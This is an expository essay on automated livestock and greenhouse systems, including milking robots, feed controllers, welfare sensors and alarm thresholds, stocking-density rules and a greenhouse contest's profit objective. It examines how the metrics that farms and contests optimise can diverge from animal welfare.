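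Lessire, Hornick and Dufrasne (2022), in *Effect of Minimum Milking Interval on Traffic and Milk Production of Cows*, tested two milking robot settings on 39 grazing cows in Belgium over 53 days. They set the minimum time between milkings at four or six hours, and the concentrate allowance at about 2 or 4 kg a day. With the four-hour minimum, the robot milked each cow 2.26 times a day instead of 2.13, and refused her 0.93 times a day instead of 1.23. Milk yield hardly changed. The larger concentrate allowance raised yield by 2.9 kg a day, or 1.25 kg of milk for each extra kilogram of concentrate.

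The robot refused about one visit in three. Between 4 pm and midnight, it refused 891 visits and milked cows on 1,113. The cows tended to arrive together when the farm switched them between day and night pastures, but a robot milks only one cow at a time. Cows in a robot herd choose when to seek milking, but the settings and the queue determine when they are milked.

### Adjusting the feed to each cow's response

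Paying out concentrate in proportion to yield treats every cow as if she responded to feed in the same way. André (2011), in *Adaptive models for operational use in dairy farming*, developed a system that estimates each cow's own response and maximises

margin = (milk price × milk yield) − (concentrate price × concentrate eaten)

Another kilogram of concentrate is worth feeding as long as the extra milk sells for more than the concentrate costs. At the average response in the Belgian trial, this is true when the price of milk per kilogram is more than 0.8 times that of concentrate. Some cows respond much more or much less than the average. André's model re-estimates each cow's response every day from her recent records, giving older records progressively less weight, and then recommends new settings for concentrate and milking interval.

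About 550 Dutch farms were using the commercial version, called Dynamic Feeding, by early 2011. In André's preliminary results, farms used 5–10% less concentrate, had almost the same milk yield, and gained €5,000 to €15,000 in income per year. The first users were clients of two feed companies who had accepted an invitation, so they may not be typical. The saving is still plausible, for the same reason that individual feeding saves protein in pigs.

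The margin covers only short-term effects on milk. If a cow keeps her yield up by drawing on her body reserves, the model could count her as efficient, and any harm to her fertility would appear months later in different records. André reported that the cows stayed in good health and condition, and thought that feeding each cow according to her response might even improve health. But he called for long-term research on body weight, health and fertility, none of which the model predicted.

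André also describes a difficulty that affects any controller that learns while it works. As the settings approach the calculated optimum, they vary less, which leaves less information for estimating how the cow would respond to other settings. Illness and faulty equipment also disturb the estimates. The model flagged 7.3% of daily yields as unusual, but in 2011 the software did not yet pass these warnings on, so farmers had to spot a sick cow themselves and then ignore the recommended settings.

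### What the performance figures reward

A milking robot is a large investment, so farms and advisers judge it by how much milk it collects. Lactanet's *Maximize robotic milking efficiency to boost profitability* describes a report for farmers that gives the kilograms of milk collected per minute of *box time* (the time a cow occupies the robot) and projects how much milk the robot could collect at full capacity.

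*Increasing the revenues from automatic milking by using individual variation* (2010, later a chapter of André's thesis) shows where a farm would gain if it maximised daily revenue per robot. The study used data from 4,915 milkings of 311 cows to model a 60-cow herd whose robot was busy 64% of the time. The last column of the table shows the study's revenue divided by the number of cows.

| | Hours between milkings | Milk per robot per day | Revenue per robot per day | Revenue per cow per day |
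|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cows, actual settings | 10.1 | 1,883 kg | €498 | €8.30 |
| 60 cows, best interval for each cow | 9.6 | 1,909 kg | €507 | €8.45 |
| 60 cows, robot busy 85% of the time | 5.7 | 1,997 kg | €529 | €8.82 |
| 80 cows, robot busy 85% of the time | about 10 | 2,535 kg | €673 | €8.41 |

Tuning the milking intervals raises revenue per robot by 2%. Adding 20 cows raises it by 35%, although revenue per cow hardly changes. The 35% figure doesn't account for the cost of buying, housing and feeding the extra cows, or for the longer queue at the robot. The robot's free time falls from 36% of the day to 15%, and the cows that lose most are presumably those that others push aside.

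Filling a robot also changes how a slow cow affects the farm's total milk. Suppose a slow cow gives 30 kg a day and occupies the robot for 22.5 minutes, while the other cows average 2 kg per minute. If the robot is full, other cows could have given 45 kg in that time, so keeping her reduces the farm's output by 15 kg a day. If the robot is idle for a third of the day, keeping her doesn't reduce output. Box time works like a limit in ration software, with a shadow price of zero until the limit binds. A farm that adds cows to raise its milk per robot therefore creates a reason to get rid of the slow ones.

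Breeding companies now select for box time directly. *More return with the milking robot index*, from the Dutch-based breeding company CRV, describes an index for robot herds based on 3.5 billion milkings. Its main component is milk per minute of robot time, corrected for fat and protein. According to CRV, using bulls that score 104 instead of the average 100 gives an extra 0.11 kg of milk per minute, or 132 kg per robot per day. The other components are a shorter interval between milkings, how quickly young cows get used to the robot, and udder health.

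CRV included udder health because cows that milk very fast can have poorer udders. It gives udder health less weight than the other components and says that the index maintains or improves udder health. As with leg health in broilers, a positive weight doesn't guarantee that result, but the trend in the daughters' udders would show whether the index achieves it. Farm Progress (2022) suggests instead selecting cows that walk in and out quickly and are easy for the robot to attach to. These traits also save box time without requiring faster milk flow, so they avoid much of the conflict with udder health.

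Milkings per cow per day, another common figure, favours keeping cows indoors. Lessire and colleagues put the average at 2.6 to 2.7 in robot herds generally and about 2 when the cows graze, since a cow at pasture has further to walk and tends to stay with the herd. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis*, which examined robots combined with grazing, notes that automatic milking has too often come with less grazing, but it also cites many studies in which farms combined the two. Grazing lowers a figure that the farm tracks, and the farm has no matching figure for the benefit to the cow.

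Margin over feed cost depends partly on the milk price, which the farm doesn't control. In the herd that Andelieri and colleagues studied, the daily margin per cow rose from R$43 in February 2022 to R$102 in August, while the milk price rose from R$2.43 to R$3.81 a litre. For a cow giving 40 litres a day, the price rise alone adds R$55 to the daily margin. That is nearly all of the increase, so the higher margin is not proof of better feeding.

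### Cows that don't suit the robot

Some cows won't enter a robot without help, and others have teats that the arm can't find. According to Michigan State University's *Breeding and raising the right cow for automatic milking systems*, one of farmers' worries about switching to robots is having to cull more cows because they don't adjust. The problem can be large in animals that breeders haven't selected for machine milking. *An AI-Driven Multimodal Monitoring System for Early Mastitis Indicators* describes an Italian farm that introduced 80 young buffalo to a robot and removed 17 from the group because they refused to enter, showed stress, gave much less milk or had the wrong shape for the arm.

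*Robot milking and relationship with culling rate in dairy cows* (2018) followed 23 farms in Galicia, in north-western Spain, for five years, starting two years before they replaced their milking parlours with robots. Culling rose after the switch, at least at first, and the reasons for culling changed. The suggested explanation is that the farm has a robot to pay off, and a sick cow, or one late in a long lactation because she has failed to conceive, takes up robot time that a better cow could use. This is consistent with the limited milking time each robot has, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effect of other changes on the farms in those years.

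Researchers have started to score cows on how well they adapt to milking robots. *Modeling the Adaptation of Dairy Cows to Automatic Milking Systems* used data from 40,233 milkings to build a "Robotic Adaptability Index" for 796 Polish cows in their first lactation. A farmer could use such a score to decide which heifers need more training, but could equally use it to decide which cows to cull.

Survival figures can also be misleading. If a farm culls the cows that cope worst with its milking robot, the remaining herd will look healthier and calmer in later surveys, even if the robot didn't improve any cow's life.

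### Are cows better off with robots?

Voluntary milking benefits cows by letting them lie down until they are ready to go to the robot. In a parlour herd, staff move a whole group at once, and *Behavior of Cows in the Lying Area* confirms that some resting cows have to get up when the gates open. They may then stand in a crowded yard until their turn.

*Impact of Automation Level of Dairy Farms in Northern and Central Germany* (Lavrijsen-Kromwijk, Demba and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest of the recent comparisons. One assessor visited 32 farms and scored them with the Welfare Quality protocol, a European system that relies mainly on examining and watching the animals. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The researchers grouped the farms by how far they had automated milking, feeding, manure removal and bedding.

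| | Not automated (10 farms) | Partly automated (10) | Highly automated (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good health | 39.2 | 41.8 | 41.6 |
| Comfort around resting | 59.3 | 58.9 | 77.7 |
| Relationship with people | 56.9 | 70.6 | 74.6 |
| Positive emotional state | 48.9 | 51.1 | 69.4 |

The differences in the last two rows were statistically significant, but those in health and resting comfort were not, and overall ratings were nearly the same across the groups. Cows on automated farms let people come closer, which is evidence against the concern that robots make cows wary of humans. The emotional-state score is weaker evidence because it depends on an observer's reading of body language, and the observer could see the machines. Technologies also received more automation points if they disturbed the animals less, which builds part of the expected result into the grouping.

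The highly automated farms had no severely lame cows. Lavrijsen-Kromwijk and colleagues credit bedding machines and hourly manure scraping rather than the milking robots, and robots alone had no detectable effect on the health score. In *Minimally Invasive Markers of Stress and Production Parameters in Dairy Cows*, which followed a farm through the installation of two robots, lameness rose slightly, though not significantly. It had been expected to fall because the cows no longer stood waiting or turned sharp corners into a parlour. The old parlour had a disinfectant footbath at its exit, which the cows walked through five times a week, and the new layout left too little room for one. The plan for the robots had covered milking but not the foot care the cows received as they left the parlour.

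Lameness matters more when cows have to walk to a robot to be milked. *Unlocking insights*, a review of the research on robot herds, explains that lame cows come late, so the farmer has to fetch them. The delay can harm their udders, and they may eat less. But a late cow also triggers an alarm, and a farmer who checks her feet when fetching her may find the lameness sooner.

Evidence on udder health leans slightly against robots. The usual measure is the *somatic cell count*, the number of cells in the milk, mostly immune cells, which rises when the udder is infected. *Robotic milking and milk quality*, by de Koning, Slaghuis and van der Vorst, found a small but significant rise in cell counts after installation when robots first spread in the Netherlands, Germany and Denmark. Later studies disagree. In the German survey, 14.4% of cows in robot herds had a high count, compared with 13.2%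 in conventional herds, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Fabri, Scherpenzeel and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining trends in bulk milk somatic cell count from dairy herds*, found that cell counts across the Netherlands fell from 2002 to 2018 and then rose. The rise from 2018 to 2023 coincided with a growing share of robot herds, but also with larger herds and older cows. Older cows tend to have higher counts, so part of the rise may be due to farmers keeping cows for longer, which is a good thing. Counts jumped steeply in 2022, partly because the milk price doubled and the national laboratory recalibrated its test. The robots probably did contribute to the rise, but only modestly.

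Some harms don't fit any of these measures. Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022), in *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare*, point out that robots disrupt cows' tendency to do things together. They also describe Dutch herds that crowded together and avoided part of their barn for no obvious reason, and so spent more time standing and less time lying, eating and drinking. A case-control study found that robots were one of several risk factors for this behavior, along with recently built barns and past investigations of stray voltage, but such a study can't show that the robots caused it.

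None of the 32 German farms gave cows access to pasture, so none could earn the protocol's top rating. The comparison therefore helps predict the effects of automating an indoor barn, but it can't show what cows lose if a farm stops grazing them to install a robot.

### Sows that wait at the feeder

Pregnant sows usually get less feed than they would choose to eat, because they would otherwise grow too fat. Many farms that keep them in groups use electronic feeding stations. A sow walks in, a gate closes behind her, a reader identifies her by her ear tag, and the machine dispenses her ration in small portions. If she comes back after finishing her ration, the machine gives her no more feed.

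Even the most timid sow can eat undisturbed inside the station, which is a clear advantage over a shared trough. But sows compete to get in. If 60 sows share a station and each takes 15 minutes, feeding them all takes 15 hours. Hungry high-ranking sows go first and may come back to try again. Tuyttens and colleagues warn that animals may fight over electronic feeders, leaving low-ranking ones fearful and thin. Animals that are slow to learn how the feeder works may also go hungry.

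The program sets the right ration for every sow, but it can dispense that ration only to a sow that enters the feeding station. Group averages hide this failure. If 57 of the 60 sows eat everything and three eat nothing, the station still delivers 95% of the planned feed. From the same records, the software can list every sow that has not eaten by a certain hour. This replaces the group average with a minimum for each animal, and it works if someone reads the list and moves the sow to a quieter pen.

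### Growing broilers along a set curve

A broiler controller can steer growth itself. The farmer chooses a target weight for each day, scales in the barn weigh birds as they step on them, and the controller decides how much feed to release. In its simplest form, it predicts tomorrow's average weight as

W(t+1) = W(t) + g · F(t)

where W(t) is today's average weight, F(t) is the feed per bird, and g is the weight gained per gram of feed. It then picks the F that brings the prediction closest to the target. Engineers call this *model predictive control*. A fuller version looks several days ahead and adds a penalty for sudden changes in feed.

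Suppose the birds weigh 900 g, tomorrow's target is 965 g, and the controller estimates g at 0.65 from recent records. It releases 65 ÷ 0.65 = 100 g of feed per bird. If the birds reach only 955 g, they gained 0.55 g per gram of feed, so the controller lowers its estimate of g, say to 0.60. With a target of 1,033 g for the following day, it now releases 78 ÷ 0.60 = 130 g. This correction keeps the flock on its curve when the feed or the weather changes. However, the controller also offers more feed when birds gain less because they are ill and need a vet.

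Whether such a controller helps the birds depends on the target growth curve. A curve close to the fastest growth the breed can manage would probably produce the lameness that Knowles and colleagues recorded on British farms. A slower curve might protect the birds' legs, since the flocks in that survey walked better when something slowed their eating. The severe rationing of broiler parents amounts to a third, much lower curve. The controller could follow all three with the same small error between actual and target weight, so that error measures how well the controller works but not whether the target was a good one.

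The target is also an average, so a flock can match its curve exactly while strong birds grow too fast and weak ones fall behind, particularly if the farm limits feed and the birds compete for it. If heavy birds with bad legs stop stepping onto the scales, the recorded average will be too low and the controller will feed the flock more.

### Barn air, and what happens when the fans stop

Climate controllers depend on their targets in the same way. In cold weather, the cheapest way to keep a barn at its set temperature is to ventilate as little as possible and let the animals' body heat warm it. Moisture and ammonia from the droppings then build up. A controller that measures only temperature would not detect this, so farms set a minimum ventilation rate. Poultry farms can also measure ammonia directly. *The Impact of Precision Livestock Farming Technologies* (2026) describes systems that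 adjust ventilation using live readings of temperature and ammonia.

A ventilation failure can kill a whole barn of animals. Suppose 30,000 broilers each give off 10 watts of heat in a closed barn that holds 5,000 cubic metres of air. Together they produce 300 kilowatts, enough to warm the air by about 3°C a minute at first, ignoring the heat absorbed by the walls and floor. If the fans stop on a hot day, the farmer may have well under an hour to act.

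A controller set to keep birds cool may have a sound objective and still let them die of heat because the power fails, a sensor breaks or the software crashes. Giving bird comfort more weight would not prevent these deaths. Tuyttens and colleagues recommend robust equipment, alarms that report a loss of power or connection, emergency generators, and suppliers who offer help around the clock. They cite research that identified technology breakdown as a risk factor for animal neglect on Danish pig and cattle farms, and they are most concerned about large, highly automated farms with few staff.

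A farm's objective can still affect how bad a breakdown becomes. A generator and a second person on call add to the cost of every kilogram of meat but add nothing to output on an ordinary day. A farm that minimises cost per kilogram over a few good years will treat both as waste unless its owner, insurer or government requires a working backup.

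## Sensors that measure welfare

Barn controllers work towards the targets people set, which are mostly yields, weights and temperatures. If a sensor could measure an animal's welfare, a farm could include welfare as a weighted term in the controller's objective, or require the controller to keep it above a minimum. *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World* (Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues, 2020) matches possible sensors to the criteria of the Welfare Quality protocol, for example cameras for body condition, tag readers at drinkers for thirst and accelerometers for rest. It also warns that existing systems mostly record health and productivity, and that these measures could come to define welfare.

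### From a signal to a score

An activity sensor contains an accelerometer, a chip that records movement and tilt. On a cow's leg, the tilt shows whether she is standing or lying, and sharp movements count as steps. On a collar, the rhythm of her head and neck shows when she is chewing the cud. Software adds up her steps and the hours she spends lying, standing and chewing, then compares the totals with earlier days. A jump in activity often means that the cow is in heat and ready for insemination, while a drop may mean that she is ill. The sensor can show that she has stopped eating, but it can't identify the cause.

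A lameness camera films cows as they walk past. Software tracks the movement of each cow's back and legs and feeds measurements such as stride length into a model. People train the model on footage of cows whose walking they have scored, so it learns to predict the score a person would give. It will miss a sore that doesn't change how the cow walks.

A sound monitor splits a barn recording into short pieces and checks them for patterns of pitch and loudness it has been trained to recognise. Researchers have used such systems to detect coughing in calves and pigs and sneezing in chickens. In a shed of several thousand hens, a single microphone measures the whole flock, so it can't identify which bird is ill or detect one that suffers quietly.

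All these scores must be checked against a reference, which for lameness is usually a person's judgement. *Applications of Technology to Record Locomotion Measurements in Dairy Cows* notes that visual scores of walking are subjective and may be unreliable. If a camera's scores match an assessor's perfectly, they will include the assessor's mistakes. *A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production* also accepts checking whether a sensor detects a change that researchers have deliberately caused. For lameness, researchers could give lame animals a painkiller and see whether the score improves.

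Someone also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Suppose a herd has 200 cows and 20 of them are lame.

| Alarm setting | Lame cows flagged | Healthy cows flagged | Reported lameness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive (catches 80% of lame cows, clears 90% of healthy ones) | 16 of 20 | 18 of 180 | 17% |
| Strict (catches 50%, clears 99%) | 10 of 20 | 2 of 180 | 6% |

At the sensitive setting, more than half the alarms are false. The strict setting gives the farmer a short, mostly accurate list but misses half the lame cows. Switching from the sensitive to the strict setting also lowers the herd's reported lameness from 17% to 6%, although the true figure is 10% throughout.

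Sani, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) found in *Application of precision livestock farming* that published lameness detection systems correctly identified between 58% and 97% of lame cows and between 42% and 99% of healthy ones. The best result came from a system that only had to tell healthy cows from severely lame ones, which is easier than spotting a mild limp.

False alarms matter because farmers stop responding to alerts. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a study in which only 21% of disease alerts led the farmer to check the cow. Farmers were more likely to check when they received fewer than 20 alerts a day.

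### Feelings and good experiences

In *Does Smart Farming Improve or Damage Animal Welfare?*, Dawkins proposes that an animal has good welfare if it is healthy and has what it wants. Sensors are already fairly good at detecting some kinds of ill health. Detecting whether an animal has what it wants is much harder, because many bodily signals show that it is excited without showing whether it likes what is happening. Cows' eye temperature fell both when they were confined for foot trimming and when they got very tasty food. Levels of "stress" hormones rise in animals trying to escape, but also in animals that have just found food or a mate.

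Dawkins proposes that researchers first find out what animals want by offering them options or making them work for something. Dairy cows, for example, will push open a heavy gate to reach a rotating brush. Researchers then record the animals in situations the animals have chosen and in situations they avoid, and keep only the signals that differ between the two. Chicks' calls pass this test because chicks call loudly at a high pitch when they are cold, hungry or alone, and twitter softly when they are warm and have company. Pigs' grunts also differ between good and bad situations, but so far they overlap too much to be reliable. Dawkins expects machine learning to find distinctions that people miss.

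This is a sound way to choose signals, and it would rule out many that are easy to record. It still depends on which options the researchers offer, because a sensor in a barn without brushes can't show that the cows would use them.

Ferguson, Davison and colleagues (2025), in *Use of animal-mounted accelerometers to identify positive welfare in dairy cattle*, tested whether ordinary leg sensors can detect when a cow is in a good mood. On four British farms, a trained observer watched each cow for five minutes and rated her on 20 terms such as "content", "playful" and "fearful". The researchers then compared the ratings of 107 cows with their sensor records. The sensors correctly classified a cow's mood as positive or negative 61% of the time, which the researchers describe as high accuracy.

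That figure is less impressive when compared with simple guessing. The observer gave positive ratings to 40 of the 57 cows at pasture and 17 of the 50 cows indoors. Guessing "positive" for every cow would have matched the ratings 53% of the time. Guessing "positive" for cows at pasture and "negative" for cows indoors would have matched them 68% of the time, without any sensor. The observer could also see where each cow was, so the observer's expectations may explain some of the difference between pasture and barn.

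The study shows that a single measure can mislead. Cows at pasture lay down for 10.2 hours a day, compared with 11.5 hours indoors, so a score that rewarded only lying time would have ranked the pastured cows lower. Ferguson and colleagues caution against reading lying time this way, because long, infrequent bouts of lying can indicate lameness.

### When most of the herd has the problem

Many systems look for animals that differ from the rest of the group. Tuyttens and colleagues point out that an algorithm may learn to treat the average as good even when the average animal is doing badly.

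Suppose a farm's cows lie down for 12 hours a day on average, with a standard deviation of one hour, and the software flags any cow more than two standard deviations below the average. A cow that lies down for 9.5 hours triggers an alarm. The farm then replaces the bedding with hard mats, and every cow lies down for three hours less. The average falls to 9 hours and the alarm threshold to 7, so the software flags no more cows than before, and a cow that lies down for 9.5 hours is above average.

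Comparing each cow with her own past would detect the change to hard mats, but only if she wore the sensor beforehand. If the software compares her with the last few weeks, the alarms will stop once she has spent all of those weeks on the new mats. Neither comparison would ever detect a problem she has had all her life. This limitation matters most for harms that breeding or housing has made common. More than a quarter of the broilers in the 2008 British survey walked badly, so a camera system trained on those flocks to recognize "normal" walking would have been trained partly on lame birds.

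A fixed standard, based on animals kept in good conditions, avoids the problem, but someone has to decide which conditions are good. A healthy Jersey cow on pasture may not be a fair standard for a Holstein in a barn. Tuyttens and colleagues recommend that an experienced person also assess the animals by hand, which gives the farm a check that doesn't depend on the herd average.

### What farms buy and who tests it

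Tuyttens and colleagues contrast the 48.6% of surveyed Italian dairy farms that had automatic heat detection with the 0.2% that automatically monitored how cows walk. The figures come from *A Survey of Italian Dairy Farmers' Propensity for Precision Livestock Farming Tools* (Abeni, Petrera and Galli, 2019), which covered 490 farms in 2016. All were in Cremona, one of the country's most intensive dairy provinces, and the 0.2% is a single farm.

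Other surveys suggest that Cremona was ahead of much of the country. Lora et al. (2020) found heat sensors on only 15% of 964 farms in north-eastern Italy. *Smart Enough?* (Lamanna, Muca and colleagues, 2026) found sensor collars on 52.8% of farms in a 2025 survey. But only 53 farms took part, and they volunteered after seeing the survey on Instagram or in a farming magazine, so the result doesn't show that use has grown. Lamanna and colleagues still describe automatic lameness detection as largely at the research or pilot stage.

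About half of the farmers in Cremona said they were interested in a system to monitor lameness. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a 2016 count of at least 11 accelerometer products for heat detection but only two sensors for lameness. A likely reason is that a missed heat delays pregnancy by about three weeks, which is easy to put in an advertisement. Tuyttens and colleagues add that farmers generally think their animals' welfare is already adequate, and may worry that better records would invite inspections.

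Stygar, Gómez and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies*, searched the market in 2020 and found 129 products that could help to assess dairy cows' welfare. Only 18 (14%) had published tests on herds other than the ones used to develop them. The share was 30% for accelerometers and 10% for cameras. In the tests, accelerometers were often accurate for lying, standing and rumination but less so for walking. Two-thirds of the studies took place on research farms, where conditions are easier to control. Stygar and colleagues also judged that the products had little potential to show whether cows could behave normally.

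The 14% figure is now old, and none of the ten camera products on that list was for detecting lameness. The 2026 review by Sani and colleagues can't directly update the figure because it covers research papers rather than products, but it gives no sign that testing has caught up. Among the dozens of systems for detecting heat and other fertility events, the review found only three papers whose models had been tested on outside data.

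Sani and colleagues also assessed how far 151 systems published between 2014 and 2024 went towards helping farmers decide what to do. About 91% stopped at interpreting the sensor data, for example by flagging a probable infection, which helps a cow only if someone then treats her. Three systems combined the data with other information, such as treatment costs, and none recommended or carried out an action. Some commercial products may do more without being described in a paper, but most published research is still about detecting problems.

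### Cameras for cows and microphones for hens

The largest recent test of welfare cameras is at Marks & Spencer, a British retailer that is installing AI monitoring on all 46 farms that supply its milk. According to FarmingUK's *AI welfare cameras rolled out across 46 M&S dairy farms* (2026), cameras in the dairy buildings track each cow's mobility, body condition, lying time, feeding time and social contact. The system, from CattleEye, combines such measurements into a "cow comfort score". DairyReporter's *M&S backs AI-powered herd monitoring as part of dairy welfare drive* (2026) adds that vets helped train the algorithm and will use the score alongside their regular visits.

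Farmers in the trials used the data to change the bedding for individual cows, redesign some stalls, and adjust feeding times so that cows spent less time standing. These changes are sensible and go further than most of the systems that Sani and colleagues reviewed. But neither outlet gives figures for lameness, injuries or disease before and after the cameras arrived, so we can't tell whether the cows are better off. Marks & Spencer says that the algorithm performs as well as a trained welfare assessor, but that claim is only about the accuracy of the score.

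How the score combines its parts will also matter. If more lying always counts as more comfort, a cow that lies down longer because her feet hurt could gain points for lying while losing them for mobility. The cameras film cows only indoors, so the score can't directly measure what a cow gains from grazing.

Sound monitoring of hens is at an earlier stage. FarmingUK's *AI trial listens for early welfare warnings in laying hens* (2026) describes a two-year trial by the British egg company Noble Foods at one free-range farm and one barn site. The project team calls the system the "Happy-o-Meter", but the trial is testing whether changes in the hens' sounds reveal changes in their health, behaviour or surroundings. It has no results yet. Because there is only one site of each type, it will be hard to separate the effect of housing from other differences between the sites.

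A retailer with 46 farms could produce much better evidence at little extra cost. It could switch on the alerts at half the farms first and have vets score the cows at all 46 without telling them which farms have the alerts on.

### When a score decides how many birds a farm may keep

A farmer has little reason to distort a welfare score used only as advice, but has more reason when the score brings in money or permission to do something profitable.

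European Union law has a long-standing example. Under Council Directive 2007/43/EC, a farm may keep up to 33 kg of broilers per square metre, or 39 kg if it meets extra requirements on ventilation and record-keeping. National authorities may allow 42 kg if the farm also has a good inspection record and mortality in at least seven consecutive flocks stays below

1% + 0.06% × age at slaughter in days

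For birds slaughtered at 40 days, the limit is 3.4%. Going from 39 kg to 42 kg lets the farm produce about 8% more chicken on the same floor area, so a flock that ends just above the limit can be expensive.

The directive counts culled birds as deaths. This stops farms from improving their figures by culling sick birds, but it also penalises a farmer for ending a bird's suffering. A farmer who culled all the birds that could hardly walk or could not stand, 3.3% at about that age in the British survey, would use up nearly the whole allowance before counting any other deaths. Birds left alive until slaughter don't count. This arithmetic shows an incentive to leave lame birds alive, but it isn't evidence that farmers do so. Comparing culling rates on farms close to the limit with those on farms well below it would help show whether they do.

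Sweden and Denmark have also linked stocking density to sores on the birds' foot pads, which inspectors score at the slaughterhouse. These sores are a better proxy in one respect, because they come largely from wet litter and the obvious way to improve the score is to keep the litter dry, which helps the birds. The weak point is that the score depends on how inspectors grade each sore. If a scheme gives half a point for each mild sore and two points for each severe one, a flock with 40 mild sores and 30 severe ones in a sample of 100 feet scores 80. An inspector who grades ten borderline sores as mild instead of severe lowers the score to 65 without any improvement in the birds' feet.

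A camera on the slaughter line would grade every foot by the same rule. Buller and colleagues mention that one equipment maker already sells such a system. Automation removes differences between inspectors, but whoever sets the cut-off between mild and severe can shift every flock's score at once.

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch, in *The dangers of AI farming*, worry about companies doing this with their own sensors. A company could truthfully say that it uses AI to watch for broken keel bones in hens, even after reducing the detector's sensitivity until it finds only the worst cases. They propose that companies publish what their systems detect and what they do about it, and that nobody be allowed to reduce a detector's sensitivity to avoid false alarms. The first proposal seems right. The second would lock in settings that produce more alarms than farmers will check, and a company could comply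 by choosing a low sensitivity from the start. Independent checks on a random sample of animals would expose both problems.

### Would better sensors mean better lives?

Dawkins thinks sensors could improve welfare if farms give it priority, partly because healthy animals are profitable. A farm with ten broiler houses can produce 3 million birds a year, so cutting mortality by one percentage point would save 30,000 birds. The financial argument works well for deaths and infectious disease but is weaker for harms that cost the farmer little, such as lameness in a single chicken. Dawkins suggests that giving animals what they want might also strengthen their immune systems, which would extend the financial argument, but says this still needs testing.

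Werkheiser, in *The shape of welfare*, doubts that better data will settle what good welfare is. Some people care most about an animal's body, some about its feelings and some about whether it can live according to its nature. These aims can conflict. A hen that goes outside can hunt for insects, but she faces more disease and predators. Werkheiser therefore wants to show shoppers a radar chart with one axis for each kind of welfare, so that they can look for the shape they prefer.

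Keeping the scores separate shows the disagreement and stops a good result on one from hiding a bad result on another. Werkheiser hopes that people will work together to make the shapes on the chart larger, but a shape's area also depends on the order of the axes. With four axes and scores of 9, 9, 1 and 1, the area is 50 if the two high scores are next to each other and 18 if they are opposite. Before a controller or a breeding programme could use the separate scores, someone would still have to turn them into weights or minimum standards.

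Tuyttens and colleagues are more worried about what the technology will do in practice. Their twelve threats fall into four groups:

- **Direct harm to animals:** breakdowns, harmful equipment, poorly tested algorithms, and a focus on what is easy to measure.
- **Changes in the farmer:** trusting the system too much or too little, spending less time with the animals, and losing the skill to spot problems.
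- **Changes in farming:** housing designed to suit the sensors, and a push towards larger, more intensive farms.
- **Changes in society:** unequal concern for different species, treating animals more as objects, and eating more of them.

The evidence is strongest for the direct harms. In one project, researchers had to redesign a tracking tag for chickens because it changed the birds' behaviour and later injured them. The new design solved these problems, but red mites then colonised the tags and the birds needed frequent treatment. Effects on society are largely speculative, as Tuyttens and colleagues acknowledge. The effect on housing is plausible but hard to measure. Cameras pick out animals more easily against a plain background, which gives farms a reason to avoid the straw and clutter that make a pen more interesting for a pig.

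Leonie Bossert, an ethicist at the University of Vienna, argues in Sentient Media's *AI Is Coming to Factory Farms* that automatic pain detection may serve the industry's interests more than the animals'. Bossert and a co-author point out that the main causes of pain, such as disease, poor housing and routine procedures, are already well known. Money spent on detecting pain could be spent on preventing it instead.

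Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch argue that monitoring will help cage systems most, because inspecting stacked cages by hand is slow and sometimes dangerous. If sensors make cages cheaper to run, average welfare could fall even as it improves in every cage, because more birds would live in cages. For example, if caged birds have a welfare score of 20, barn birds have a score of 50, and 30% of birds live in cages, the average is 41. If sensors raise the score in cages to 30 but make cages so profitable that they hold 70% of birds, the average drops to 36.

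Nobody has shown that this is happening. In Cremona, 73.8% of the largest herds had heat sensors, compared with 20.9% of the smallest, but large farms may find sensors easier to afford. The risk also depends on the law. Where a country bans cages or limits stocking density, sensors can't make the banned systems profitable. The United States has no federal limit on stocking density, so the outcome there depends much more on what is cheapest to produce.

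## Greenhouse algorithms that maximise profit

Farms and equipment makers seldom publish the exact objective their software maximises. The Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a contest run by Wageningen University & Research (WUR) in the Netherlands, is an exception. In four editions since 2018, international teams have written algorithms to run identical greenhouse compartments, and the organisers have published the scoring rules and results. Because every team tries to raise the same score, the contest is close to a controlled test of a written objective.

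*Autonomous Greenhouse Cultivation of Dwarf Tomato* (Maree, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2024 edition. Five teams and the organisers each ran a 96 m² compartment. Staff moved the young plants in on 3 September. The teams could revise their code until 15 September, then had no access to it until harvest about two months later. The algorithms set the heating, ventilation, lamps, screens, carbon dioxide and irrigation, and determined when staff would space out the pots and harvest.

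In WUR's *These 5 teams are to compete in 4th edition*, the goal of the Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge is to achieve high yield and quality from sustainable inputs "and thus maximize net profit". The official rules, WUR's *4th International Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge* (2024), have "low carbon footprint" in their subtitle but give 75% of the points for net profit and 25% for pest control. Carbon emissions therefore affected a team's score only through its energy bill.

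### How the contest priced a tomato plant

The algorithms had to maximise net profit per square metre of greenhouse per day:

net profit = [G − Σ (F + V_d) · a_d] ÷ (ā · D)

- G is the price of a pot at harvest, minus €0.75 for the plant, pot and soil.
- F is the fixed cost per square metre per day, which covers the greenhouse, the lamps and a charge for each change of spacing.
- V_d is the cost of electricity, heating and carbon dioxide on day d, per square metre.
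- a_d is the area that one pot occupies on day d, and ā is its average over the whole crop.
- D is the number of days from planting to harvest.

In words, the formula takes what a pot earns, subtracts the cost of the space it occupied, and divides the result by the average area per pot and by the number of days. (The formula in the paper omits the division by D, but the published results include it.)

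Most dwarf tomatoes are sold to garden-centre customers, according to WUR's *4th edition of Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge is now really underway*, and their value comes from how they look. Maree and colleagues could not unambiguously measure ornamental value from overhead photographs or crop weight, so they priced the ripe fruit instead. Pricing the fruit also suited a possible second market, in which growers would pick it and sell it as cherry tomatoes.

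A pot was worth nothing if less than a third of its fruit was ripe. Otherwise its price rose with the weight of ripe fruit, up to a maximum of €1.80 at 150 g. Fruit with more than 7% dry matter, a sign of quality, earned a small bonus on top of that.

### Why crowded plants won

Dividing through by the area gives a simpler version of the formula:

net profit = G × (average pots per m²) ÷ D − (average daily cost per m²)

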